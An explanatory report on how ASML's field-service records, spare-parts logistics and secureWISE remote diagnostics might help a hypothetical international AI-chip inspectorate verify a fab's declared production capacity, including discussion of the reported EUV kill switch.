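# What ASML's service work and remote diagnostics could tell an AI inspectorate about chip production

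## The machines, the company that services them and the declaration to be checked

Photolithography is the step in chipmaking that uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The printing machine is called a scanner, and the largest maker of scanners is ASML, a company in Veldhoven in the Netherlands. ASML sells its machines to chip factories, known as fabs, and maintains them for years through on-site engineers and a remote connection. Its staff therefore learn things about the world's chip production that most governments do not know.

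That knowledge could matter to a kind of treaty that does not yet exist. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrain the development of advanced AI by controlling the chips it runs on. Someone would have to check what each party's fabs make. No state has set up an inspectorate for this, but its basic task would be to judge whether a state's declaration of its chip-making capacity is accurate.

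### How a scanner prints a wafer

A modern wafer is 300 millimetres across. Before it reaches the scanner, another machine coats it with resist, a film that changes chemically where light strikes it. Inside the scanner, sensors map the height of the wafer's surface and find the marks left by earlier layers, so the new pattern aligns with the old ones to within a few nanometres.

The pattern sits on a mask called a reticle. Light carries it through optics that shrink it, usually by a factor of four, onto a rectangular field of the wafer no larger than 26 by 33 millimetres. The machine is called a scanner because a slit of light sweeps across the field while the reticle and wafer move in step. The wafer then shifts and the machine exposes the next field. Covering the whole wafer takes on the order of a hundred fields and well under a minute.

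An exposure pass is one trip of one wafer through a scanner to print one pattern. Afterwards the fab develops the resist, etches or implants the exposed areas, strips the resist, lays down new material and sends the wafer round again. A wafer of advanced processors goes through this loop several dozen times over months. The process recipe fixes how many passes each wafer needs, so a count of passes can help an inspector estimate the number of wafers.

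### Why advanced chips need EUV

Two kinds of scanner matter here. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the older kind, and its most advanced form, immersion, exposes the wafer through a film of water using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres. A standard formula gives the finest repeating lines that a scanner can print in one pass:

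half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process, and for a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion scanners reach an NA of 1.35, so their physical limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. The standard EUV scanner has an NA of 0.33, but its short wavelength gives it a limit of about 10 nanometres. In practice, fabs print at half-pitches somewhat above these limits.

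A fab can print features below the immersion limit without EUV. It can split one dense pattern over several reticles and print them one after another, or print once and use deposited films to multiply the lines. Both methods add processing steps, and splitting the pattern also adds passes and chances for misalignment. A layer that takes one EUV pass in one fab may take several DUV passes in another, so an inspector needs to know which kind of machine made the passes, and for which process, to interpret a count of them.

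Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It generates the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. As a result, the machine is very large and expensive and needs a lot of upkeep.

Leading AI chips are made using EUV for their finest layers and DUV for many of the others. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips that go into AI hardware, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They add that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process (a trade name, not a measurement of the chip), which probably only two or three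 plants support. The dependence on EUV is not absolute, because China's emerging supply chain produces some notable AI chips, according to the same commentary, and Chinese fabs have had to work with DUV machines.

### One supplier

ASML makes every EUV scanner in commercial use. It also sells most immersion DUV scanners, and its one established competitor in that market is Nikon of Japan.

The installed base, meaning all the machines at customers' sites, is known less precisely than the market share. ASML sold close to 50 EUV scanners in 2025, and its yearly sales since the first production models add up to roughly 300. That total is only an estimate of how many are in use. The DUV base runs to several thousand machines, many of them old and far from the leading edge. Service and upgrades for all these machines brought in about a quarter of ASML's revenue of roughly €33 billion in 2025.

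The small number of EUV machines helps an inspectorate. There are only a few hundred, far fewer than the chips they produce, and each is very large, comes from the same factory and needs regular servicing.

### What the proposals ask of fabs

Chips are hard to find once they have left the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that some 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip came under control at the point of production, states would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The scheme therefore depends on an accurate production count, because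 if a fab under-reports its output, every later register of chips starts from the wrong number.

Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare involve chip fabs. Six include tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections and two include export controls on fab equipment. The comparison omits the equipment controls that Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as a way to reduce the number of countries that inspectors must cover.

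Scher and Thiergart come closest to describing the job of checking a declaration. They want human inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews inside fabs, partly to confirm that a plant has "the manufacturing capacity claimed", but they do not say how an inspector would confirm it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating the most chips a fab could produce from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Inspectors could also infer from the presence of an EUV scanner what class of chip the site can make. This method is sensible and inexpensive, but it gives only the fab's maximum output. A fab running at half its maximum could double its output without installing a new machine, and a count of machines would not reveal the increase.

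How hard verification is depends on what the agreement forbids. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades each measure by how ready the technology is. Verifiably shutting down a fab gets the top grade, because satellite images and electricity readings can confirm the shutdown. Inspecting a working fab to check that it makes no more than a permitted number of chips, or only authorised designs, gets a middling grade, meaning that real-world use would still take significant effort. A capacity declaration belongs to this harder case, since a fab that is shut down doesn't need one.

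Scher and colleagues put the demands into treaty language. Their Article VI would have a technical body monitor AI chips from fabrication through packaging and assembly, and would require production to stop wherever monitoring isn't feasible. A council, made up at first of the United States and China, could cap yearly output so that no party builds up enough spare capacity to break out of the agreement quickly. Any sale of chip-making equipment, even between parties, would need the council's consensus. Article VI leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written. The Netherlands, home of the company that knows the machines best, would not initially have a seat on the council.

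*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes checking what chips do after they are made, rather than starting at the fab. Its six layers of verification rely on security features in the chips, devices attached to them, and human sources, meaning whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. These layers could operate alongside a fab declaration and would give some protection if the declaration were inaccurate.

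The most detailed treatment of the machines is also the oldest. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines an agreement under which states report their cutting-edge AI chips, and the machines that make them, to an international organisation, with locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers. He then goes through the ways to cheat:

- A state reports its machines honestly but understates production. Inspectors could fit instruments to the machines or their power supply, look for undeclared purchases of materials, and watch what leaves the fab's gates.
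- A state hides extra machines inside a declared fab. Inspectors could search for them, check the building against its plans to find secret rooms, and look for machine parts coming in.
- A state builds a secret fab. Satellites might spot the construction, sales by fab suppliers might give it away, and inspectors could demand access to a suspect site.

Baker says explicitly that this is not a policy suggestion. He wanted to show that methods with precedents in nuclear arms control could work, which leaves open whether fab owners would accept them.

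The proposals differ in how much they make of lithography machines, and more sharply in what they expect from the companies that build them.

| Proposal | Use of lithography or other chip-making machines | Role of the makers |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | States register machines by unique identifier; instruments on the machines monitor output | Inspectors monitor suppliers' sales, perhaps with cameras at the most centralised suppliers |
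| Wasil and colleagues | Inspectors count machines to set a ceiling on output | ASML appears as the maker of EUV systems |
| Scher and Thiergart | Tracking EUV machines helps to prevent covert production | Key parts of the supply chain register their production facilities |
| Barnett and colleagues | Authorities restrict access to EUV machines | Suppliers help to trace shipments of chips |
| Scher and colleagues | EUV machines count as a key input to monitor; transfers of equipment need approval | ASML appears as the sole maker of EUV machines |
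| Koopmanschap and Barten | Tracking equipment would strengthen fab controls if smaller, covert fabs became feasible | ASML appears as one of the few suppliers that make monitoring practicable |

These provisions treat the maker as a seller whose deliveries an authority can count or block. Even Baker, who goes furthest, covers only sales. A delivery record shows where a machine went on one day, but the maker's engineers may return to service it for the next twenty years. None of the fab measures listed here makes use of that service relationship.

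### A declaration in six lines

Baker's register of machines is the nearest published precedent for a capacity declaration, but it is mostly an inventory. An official who wants to know what a fab produces also needs figures for activity and output. The model declaration in the next table gives these in six lines. Both the declaration and the fab it describes are invented for illustration. The fab has 10 EUV scanners and starts 30,000 wafers a month, each of which needs 20 EUV passes.

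| Line | What the state declares | The invented fab |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sites | Location and buildings of every fab | One site |
| 2. Scanners | Model and serial number of each machine | 10 EUV scanners |
| 3. Running hours | Hours in which each scanner processed wafers | No more than 7,200 in a 30-day month (10 scanners × 720 hours) |
| 4. Exposure passes | Passes per month, by kind of scanner | 600,000 EUV passes (30,000 × 20) |
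| 5. Wafer starts | Blank wafers entering production each month, by process | 30,000 on a single process |
| 6. Chips | Finished chips, by product | A number that depends on chip size and on the share of chips that work |

A real fab of this type would also have DUV scanners, and a full declaration would list them in the same way. The example covers only EUV scanners to keep the arithmetic simple.

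The second line asks for serial numbers because, with only a count, a state could move one machine between two sites and show it to inspectors twice. The fifth line asks for wafer starts by process because two processes in the same building can need quite different numbers of EUV passes. The sixth line is there because a scanner prints whatever pattern the reticle carries. Scher and colleagues point out that some of the processes behind AI chips also make chips for smartphones. They expect inspectors to tell the two apart easily, partly by the large amount of high-bandwidth memory attached to an AI chip. But the manufacturer attaches that memory during packaging, after the wafer has left the scanners, so inspectors can't use this sign on a half-finished wafer.

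A state trying to deceive the inspectorate could falsify any of the six lines. It could leave an eleventh scanner off the list, process more wafers on the ten declared ones than it admits, or report AI chips as phone chips. Suppose the invented fab reports starting 30,000 wafers a month on the declared process but really starts 33,000. Its scanners would then make 60,000 undeclared passes a month, as many as each of the ten would make if they shared the declared work equally.

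## What service engineers see and write down

Whether anyone at ASML would notice those 60,000 extra passes depends on who works near the machines and what they write down. ASML says on an undated web page that its support organisation has around 10,000 people, counting both service engineers and applications specialists, who help fabs get more out of their machines. Its *Strategic report* for 2025 gives more than 60 locations on three continents, but that figure covers all the company's sites, not only those that do service.

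### Delivery and acceptance

An EUV scanner has more than 100,000 parts, and shipping it takes 40 containers, 20 trucks and three full Boeing 747s, according to an ASML slide presentation (2023). ASML's install engineers assemble the machine in the customer's fab and then qualify it, testing it there until it meets the agreed specification. These acceptance tests produce the first record of interest to an inspector, because it should link a serial number to a building, a date and a measured speed.

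A scanner's measured speed can differ from its advertised speed. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*, the EXE:5200B, ASML's latest EUV model, reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance testing. ASML's annual report gives 175. The two figures probably rest on different test conditions, so to know what a particular scanner can do, an inspector would need that scanner's test record, including the test conditions.

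### Shifts and escalations

Once the fab has accepted the machine, the fab's operators run it and ASML's first-line engineers look after it on site. Specialists in particular modules form the second line of support, and a global support centre forms the third.

ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a second-line EUV engineer's day in Chandler, Arizona. At seven in the morning he reads the pass-down report, the night team's summary of the customer's problems and what it did about them over the last 12 hours. By eight he is preparing for a customer meeting, where he presents slides on the problem, the plan and the expected result. When a scanner is down, first-line engineers work on it while he reads its data remotely and coordinates the repair. He asks the fab for extra time on the machine only when he can justify it. Local teams solve about 95 percent of issues, and he takes others to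 a regional support network.

At one report every 12 hours, a site produces about 730 pass-downs a year. *Field Service Engineer* (2026), an ASML job advertisement, also lists work orders, field service reports, system problem reports and monthly reports among the engineer's duties. In ordinary service practice, a work order opens a job, and a field service report records what the engineer found, did and replaced. The advertised job is on ASML's electron-beam inspection machines, but the same support organisation looks after its scanners, so scanner engineers probably fill in much the same forms.

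An inspector should expect these papers to contain much more detail about troubled machines than about healthy ones. Engineers write a pass-down to tell the next shift what is wrong, so a scanner that has run all night without a fault may get one line or none.

ASML evidently pools at least part of what its machines and field staff record, so an inspector would not have to collect everything fab by fab. The Delft University of Technology project *Categorical based feature modeling on a zero inflated performance measure* used a year of errors from ASML's DUV scanners at customers' sites. Van Santen (2024), in *Data-driven Priority Setting for Improvements on Service Procedures and Sequences*, built a model to rank tickets containing feedback on service procedures.

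### Maintenance, breakdown, upgrade and removal

Planned maintenance doesn't follow a fixed calendar that an inspector could check visits against. Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues (2023) note in *Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy* that makers typically have no authority over how customers maintain their machines. If ASML redesigns a weak component, it can fit the new version whenever an old one fails, but it needs the customer's consent to replace parts that still work.

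Engineers also fit routine jobs into gaps. ASML's product page for an immersion scanner, *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, advertises a maintenance scheduler that uses idle time. In *Influence of Spare Parts Service Measures on the Performance of Front-End Wafer Production Process*, Lamghari-Idrissi, Soellaart and colleagues (2019) observe that in practice preventive work happens while a machine is already down for repair. An inspectorate could therefore infer little from a missing maintenance visit.

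Breakdowns leave firmer evidence. Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues divide a repair into four steps: diagnosing the fault, waiting for parts, swapping the component and returning the machine to working condition. A stopped scanner costs the fab about €72,000 an hour, according to a 2014 ASML figure cited by Neefs and colleagues, and the fab can need up to 27 days to recover from a 24-hour stop. A fab that depends on ASML for repairs would lose a lot of money by keeping ASML's engineers out, even for a day.

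Upgrades matter to a capacity declaration because they raise a fab's possible output without adding a machine. In 2025 ASML upgraded NXE:3800E scanners, its standard EUV model, in customers' fabs to the full specification of new ones, including a speed of 220 wafers an hour. Wasil and colleagues would set a ceiling on output by counting machines. That ceiling would be too low if the inspector counted an upgraded scanner at its old speed. The service file is the natural place to look for the upgrade.

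ASML estimates that about 95 percent of the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use, some of them with a second owner. It refurbishes old machines, and its install engineers will dismantle a scanner and set it up elsewhere. ASML then has a record of the move from both sites, but it has none if the owner hires someone else to do the work or puts the machine in storage.

### Spare parts and the Eindhoven study

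Parts orders are a second record of the same repairs. ASML keeps spare parts close to customers' machines and claims to meet more than 99 percent of requests within 24 hours. In a thesis on ASML's supply chain, Muller describes a control tower that monitors warehouses worldwide and acts when stocks become unbalanced.

Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues simulated such a network using average values from practice. They assumed that the warehouses were in or very close to the fab, and allowed 12 hours to bring a part from another warehouse in the region, 72 hours for an emergency shipment from the central warehouse, and 14 days for normal restocking.

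Broken parts travel back through the supply chain. In Neefs and colleagues' model, a failed part goes either to a repair centre and then back to the local warehouse, or to salvage, depending on the result of an inspection. Szarszewski, in *Predictive Analytics of Defective Machinery Parts in Reverse Supply Chain*, found that ASML could forecast these returns month by month with low error. One repair can leave three traces that an inspector could compare: the engineer's report, the new part going out and the old part coming back.

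ASML has also changed how it measures the service that this network provides. Lamghari-Idrissi, van Hugten and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML*, a peer-reviewed paper with Eindhoven University of Technology, describe a redesign that began in 2017. Customers had become more concerned about rare but very long stops, which the usual measures captured badly. A companion paper, *Reducing risks in spare parts service contracts with a long downtime constraint* (2020), explains the difference between three measures:

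- **Fill rate** is the share of parts requests that the maker meets directly from stock. It puts no limit on how long the customer waits for the rest.
- **Downtime waiting for parts**, the industry's standard for more than a decade, looks at the average wait. The maker can offset one very slow delivery with several fast ones.
- **Extreme long downtime** counts the stops that last longer than an agreed threshold. The contract permits a certain number of them, and the maker pays a penalty for each one beyond that.

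An example shows why the choice matters. Suppose two fabs each need ten parts. At the first fab, nine parts arrive after an hour and the tenth after 72 hours. At the second, every part takes 8.1 hours. The average wait is 8.1 hours at both, but with a threshold of 12 hours, and leaving aside the other repair steps, the first fab has had one extreme long downtime and the second none.

After pilots, ASML extended the new approach to its worldwide installed base in 2020. The number of extreme long downtimes fell by 20 percent, and Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues estimate that the semiconductor industry avoids €1.5 billion in losses a year as a result. That estimate deserves some caution, partly because two of the four researchers worked at ASML.

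ASML's downtime records matter more to an inspectorate than the savings do. ASML probably could not count long stops worldwide without timing them at its customers' sites by a common rule, so the records should be comparable between fabs and between countries. They show when a scanner could not run, but they don't distinguish a working scanner that sits idle from one that prints day and night.

The contract file holds something closer to running hours, the customer's estimate of how heavily it will use the machines. The customer gives the maker this estimate before signing, because heavier use means more failures and more parts. *Reducing risks in spare parts service contracts with a long downtime constraint* describes these estimates as hard to make and usually conservative. It is therefore normal for machines to run harder than the customer estimated, and an inspector shouldn't read the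 gap as a sign of cheating. Parts use might also serve as a rough gauge of running time.

### What the engineer needs to know and what he may glimpse

The next table separates what a repair requires from what an engineer might also learn while doing it. This distinction is an inference from the duties described above, since no published ASML document makes it.

| Information | How an engineer would come to know it |
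|---|---|
| Condition of the scanner, its faults and its downtime | Every repair requires it |
| Parts fitted and removed | Every replacement requires it |
| Neighbouring scanners | By sight on the way through the cleanroom, and from pass-downs if ASML services them |
| Number of wafers the fab produces | Not necessary for a repair, though some support staff learn it for other work |
| Names of chips or of the fab's customers | Not necessary for a repair; only by chance |

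Engineers also see the machine at unrepresentative moments. User research for *Applied Design Research of the Operator-Machine Interaction of ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Systems* found that ASML staff use a scanner's control panel rarely but for long stretches, while the fab's operators use it often and briefly. Engineers who come to install, repair or upgrade a scanner will mostly find it stopped. They can therefore reliably report that it exists and what faults it has, but they see little of its normal working day.

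Inspectors should not count on finding photographs in the service file, because fabs are wary of cameras. Wolff Zatezalo (2020), in *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic*, describes how ASML's experts guided engineers through repairs by headset and smartphone when travel bans kept the experts at home. The method worked, but an ASML support manager told her that having a camera in the field was still "very taboo", and a streaming one even more so.

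Some ASML staff see production figures. ASML (2024) profiles a director of customer service applications whose team helps a leading chipmaker process more wafers on its newest scanners. A more specific case appears in ASML's *Strengthening our customers' trust*, an internal text from about 2021 or 2022. It is marked confidential but is posted on a writer's public portfolio site, so its provenance is weak.

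In that account, an ASML team looked into excessive downtime at TSMC's Fab 15B. The team found that staff spent more than 300 hours a month cleaning the immersion hood, the part that holds the water over the wafer. It proposed a cleaning wafer that could run during production and solve 80 percent of the contamination problems. ASML put the gain at 1,700 wafers a day.

Eighty percent of 300 hours is 240 hours a month, or eight hours a day, and 1,700 wafers in eight hours is about 212 an hour. That is a plausible speed for a single immersion scanner, so the 1,700 are probably exposure passes rather than finished wafers. If the account is genuine, ASML's team knew how many hours the fab had lost and could convert them into passes, the fourth line of the model declaration. TSMC shared the data because it wanted more output, a reason that doesn't apply when an engineer comes to replace a pump.

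### Fabs that maintain their own scanners

All these records depend on ASML doing the work. Neefs and colleagues write that chipmakers often prefer to leave maintenance to the maker, which implies that some do at least part of it themselves. ASML's training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan teach customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines. ASML's service page gives no figure for how much of the work customers do. Some Chinese fabs have a further reason to learn this work, because export rules restrict the service they can get.

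ASML records less about a fab's repairs as the fab's own technicians take over more of the work. If they fix a fault alone, ASML may have no work order, field service report or pass-down entry for it. If they order a part from ASML, the order shows when the fab bought it, but not necessarily when the technicians fitted it or on which scanner. Parts orders become less informative still if the fab builds up its own stock or finds another supplier. Difficult repairs and major upgrades would probably stay with ASML longest, since they need its specialists and tools.

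A service file with few entries could mean that a scanner hardly runs, that it runs without trouble, or that the fab repairs it without ASML's help. To tell these apart, an inspector would need the fab's own maintenance log, which the state under inspection controls.

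## What the remote connection sends out and what it can command

A scanner keeps logs even when no engineer opens a work order, and some of them go to ASML over a network. These logs could fill gaps in sparse service records, such as a month in which the machine ran without trouble. But the data leave the fab only through a connection that the fab controls.

Gerhardt (2025), a system engineer at ASML, gives an unusually direct account of this connection in *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*. He presented the talk in December 2025 at a conference of PDF Solutions, the Californian company that owns the network, secureWISE. ASML has used secureWISE since 2005, and Gerhardt says it supports all of ASML's equipment. This presumably means that any type of ASML machine can use it, but not necessarily that every machine is connected.

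### From the scanner to ASML

A fab runs machines from dozens of makers, and each maker would like a line into its own. secureWISE gives them a shared one. According to PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Balancing Security and Access in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, it consists of a private network for fabs and equipment makers and a server at each fab. A log file would take roughly this route:

1. The scanner writes the file to its own disk.
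2. An ASML engineer, or a scheduling program, asks for the file. The server at the fab checks who is asking and whether that user may reach that machine.
3. The server scans the file for viruses and enters the transfer, with its time, in an audit log.
4. The file crosses the private network to ASML through an encrypted tunnel, with a second layer of encryption inside it.

The audit log would be useful to an inspector even without the files. It records when a file left the fab, so the inspector could compare it with ASML's list of the files that arrived.

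PDF Solutions maintains the servers, including those inside the fabs, so it is a third party to the exchange. PDF Solutions (2025) announced in March that it had bought secureWISE from Telit IOT Solutions, and said the purchase would extend its network to most of the world's 300-millimetre fabs. An American company therefore runs the channel between a Dutch manufacturer and fabs in Taiwan or South Korea. An inspectorate that wanted the transfer records might have to deal with all three parties.

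*Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor* (Abegglen, 2025), the network owner's talk at the same conference, counts more than 100 equipment makers, over 300 manufacturing locations and tens of thousands of machines on secureWISE. Yet much of the talk argues against fabs that refuse remote access. The reasons Abegglen lists are that it isn't safe, that security policy forbids it, or that only a few privileged suppliers may have it. He calls this a dogma that has survived for more than 20 years without re-evaluation. He is selling the alternative, but the number of slides he spends on the objection suggests that customers still raise it.

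If a fab doesn't allow a remote connection, files can still leave by USB drive or email attachment, which Abegglen names as riskier routes. An inspector would need to know whether each scanner has a connection and since when. Otherwise, a gap in ASML's data could mean an idle machine, a broken connection or a fab that never agreed to connect.

### What ASML can do through the link, and who can refuse

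Gerhardt lists several uses of the connection, and the fab's control over them differs.

The simplest use of the remote connection is copying files. An ASML engineer can fetch a file on demand, or a scheduler can do so unattended. According to PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment*, an undated product page, the scheduler can start a transfer at a fixed time or when a particular event occurs. The company advertises the scheduler to equipment makers as a way to collect log files every day from all their machines worldwide. Gerhardt confirms that ASML runs scheduled downloads, but he doesn't say how often or from how many scanners.

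ASML also reaches the machines over HTTP, the protocol that carries ordinary web pages, partly for automated performance monitoring. Gerhardt says that lithography equipment needs such monitoring around the clock, and that delays and limited bandwidth are a concern. If ASML monitors most connected scanners this way, its data would show far more of a machine's normal operation than an engineer sees on a visit.

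The fab decides in advance whether to allow downloads and monitoring. Its administrators use the server to limit access to each machine to authorised users. Transfers can also be limited to specific files and folders, though PDF Solutions doesn't make clear whether the fab, the equipment maker or both can set that limit. Once the permissions are in place, the fab doesn't have to approve each scheduled download.

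Live sessions use VNC, a common system for showing one computer's screen on another. In view mode, an ASML engineer in another country sees the scanner's screen. In control mode, the engineer can also operate the machine, but only after an operator at the fab approves. Gerhardt states this condition only for control mode, so viewing may require only the administrator's general permission. Abegglen adds that secureWISE can log a session and play it back, which would let the fab, and perhaps an inspector, see what the engineer saw.

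ASML can also send what Gerhardt calls authorised commands, though he doesn't explain who authorises them. Abegglen describes the remote execution of whitelisted commands (commands on a list approved in advance), which is probably the same function. ASML has published no such list for its scanners, so outsiders don't know whether it includes a command to stop exposing wafers, or whether the fab can remove commands from it.

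Finally, the remote connection can also carry files to the machine. Abegglen mentions updates to a machine's operating system and applications, and Gerhardt lists software patches and upgrades among the purposes of ASML's data work. An update can change what a machine does and what it records, so an inspector comparing logs from different years should check whether the software changed between them.

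Whatever permissions it has set, the fab can also disconnect the line. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* cites Bloomberg's account of an internal presentation, which says that EUV scanners communicate continuously with ASML. If that is right, ASML would notice the disconnection. Cutting the line would also slow repairs. Downtime is expensive, so an ordinary chipmaker has good reason to stay connected, but a state with something to hide might accept the expense.

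### What a scanner records, and how much of it leaves the fab

A scanner measures and aligns every wafer before exposing it, so its computers must handle information about every pass. An inspector would want that information, but ASML does not necessarily receive it.

The next table lists the main kinds of data and the public evidence that they reach ASML. ASML has not published its log formats, so the descriptions in the middle column are based on how a scanner works.

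| Kind of data | What it would describe | Public evidence that it reaches ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | The fault, its time and the part of the machine concerned | Strong: ASML analyses error logs, and the Delft project used field data of this kind |
| Machine status | Whether the scanner is working, waiting or down | Fairly strong: PDF Solutions offers makers scheduled collection of status data, and Gerhardt describes constant monitoring |
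| Performance | Measures such as speed, light power and accuracy | Good for the category, but Gerhardt doesn't name the measures |
| Calibration | Settings and test results that keep the machine within tolerance | Partial: ASML has tuned EUV light sources at a customer, but has not described the route the data took |
| Wafer events | The loading, measurement, exposure and unloading of each wafer | None for routine transfer |
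| Recipes and process data | The exposure settings for a layer and the job they belong to | None for routine transfer; PDF Solutions stresses the fab's control over access |

There appears to be no public list of the data fields sent over the remote connection, so the boundary between the last two rows and the others is uncertain. An error log, for instance, might include the name of the job running when the fault occurred, and a fab might or might not remove it. A performance file might contain a running total of exposures.

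Semiconductor Engineering's *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges through Robust Industry Standards and Globally Secure Frameworks* names three standards from the trade association SEMI (E187, E188 and E191), which cover the cybersecurity of fab equipment but don't prescribe which readings a fab must pass to the equipment maker. Another SEMI standard, GEM, governs the traffic between a machine and the fab's own host computer, including alarms, recipes and reports of events such as the start and end of processing. None of this traffic has to pass through ASML, so an inspectorate is more likely to find wafer-level records on the fab's host than through the remote connection.

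ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, according to Bloomberg. Proprietary data would certainly include recipes, but it might not include exposure counts, because ASML could need them to judge wear. Chipmakers also guard their production volumes closely, though, so an inspector can't tell whether the counts are proprietary without ASML's definition of the term.

The scanner may not hold the complete logs. PDF Solutions offers fabs a function that moves data to a separate store and then erases the files from the scanner, because a full disk can crash the machine. Missing logs may therefore be the result of routine cleanup, and the inspector should next ask for the data in the store. Moving the logs also gives the fab a chance to alter them before anyone else reads them.

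Public figures for the volume of data are imprecise. ASML (2026) says its systems generate terabytes, without giving a period or a number of machines. Gerhardt says machine data has grown threefold in ten years, which is about 12 percent a year. When PDF Solutions announced its purchase of secureWISE, it put all equipment makers' combined traffic at "multiple petabytes" a year.

If that means three petabytes, spread evenly over 30,000 machines, each machine would send 100 gigabytes a year, or about 270 megabytes a day. Scanners probably send more than the average machine, but the figure suggests that fabs keep much of the raw data. The estimate is rough, partly because the owner's numbers are hard to reconcile. Abegglen describes the total as exabyte-scale, yet even ten petabytes a year for 20 years would come to only a fifth of an exabyte.

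An inspector would need very little of this data. The invented fab in the model declaration makes 600,000 EUV passes a month. If a 100-byte line recorded the machine and time of each pass, a month's records would take up 60 megabytes. The difficulty in counting passes is therefore getting permission to see the right files, rather than handling their size.

### What ASML does with the data

ASML collects this data mainly to keep scanners running. Gerhardt mentions performance monitoring, predictive maintenance, analytical troubleshooting and the improvement of yield, the share of chips that work. Yield improvement is the most interesting to an inspector because it is hard to do without knowing something about the wafers. But Gerhardt doesn't say what data customers share for this, and they may share it project by project, as TSMC apparently did with the cleaning problem at Fab 15B.

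In June 2026 ASML described pilots with the French company Mistral AI in which AI systems searched error logs and service records for the root causes of faults. ASML says the systems identified certain sub-system errors more than 70 percent faster than before and matched the accuracy of its engineers, but these results come from early pilots and it doesn't give the number of cases. Still, the pilots show that ASML can analyse machine logs together with its engineers' written reports. An inspector checking the logs against the reports would want to do much the same, though a tool's ability to find faults doesn't prove that it can find undeclared production.

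The monitoring is also less complete than "around the clock" might suggest. ASML has advertised for an architect of proactive monitoring and diagnostics, whose tasks include "enabling the proactive monitoring strategy" for field teams and helping create the diagnostic roadmap. The undated advertisement seems to describe work in progress. It also requires candidates to have legal access to technology controlled under US export rules, a condition that could be awkward for an inspectorate with staff from many countries.

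### The report that ASML could disable EUV machines

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. The South African news site TechCentral republished the article in full. Two anonymous sources said US officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. Two others, also anonymous, said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The central claim therefore rests on two people's account of a conversation, and the article mentions no demonstration or test.

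Bloomberg describes the mechanism only briefly. It says that an EUV machine needs regular servicing and updates, and that "as part of that" ASML can remotely force a shutoff that would act as a kill switch. The article applies this only to EUV machines, so an inspector can't learn anything from it about DUV machines.

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry all declined to comment, and ASML declined again when asked for TNW's *Chip wars* (2024). Their silence doesn't confirm that a kill switch exists. ASML sells to rival countries, so it has reason not to advertise one, but a denial could undercut the reassurance it had just given its government. ASML also told the Dutch current-affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025), in a written reply, that it never shares information about its customers.

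Later statements about remote shutdown add less to the report than they seem to. Within days of the report, a lawmaker asked Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about it. "It can be done," he replied, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). But he explained that this is true of any machinery connected online, in any industry, and he described no function of ASML's scanners.

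Two of the Bloomberg reporters repeated their claim in a Dutch book, *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (Baazil and Koc, 2025). They write that ASML employees told Dutch officials the machine could be stopped remotely, and that a Taiwanese minister later confirmed the kill switch exists. If they mean Wu, this is a stronger claim than he made. They also say their important revelations always rest on several sources, but the book can't count as independent confirmation because it comes from the same reporters.

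ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) responds to the new Dutch book in general terms. It calls claims in the book "highly inaccurate" and denies that the company offered to act on behalf of any government or knowingly broke an agreement with one. The first denial evidently answers the allegation in the Tom's Hardware headline *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*. The statement doesn't mention a remote shutoff. ASML could be able to stop a machine without having offered to do so for a government, so the denial neither supports nor undermines the 2024 report.

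The Dutch government is unlikely to clear the matter up. In July 2026 the trade minister answered parliamentary questions about a different story, a US concern that EUV technology had reached China. In that reply, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote that the cabinet does not publicly discuss individual companies or its contacts with them.

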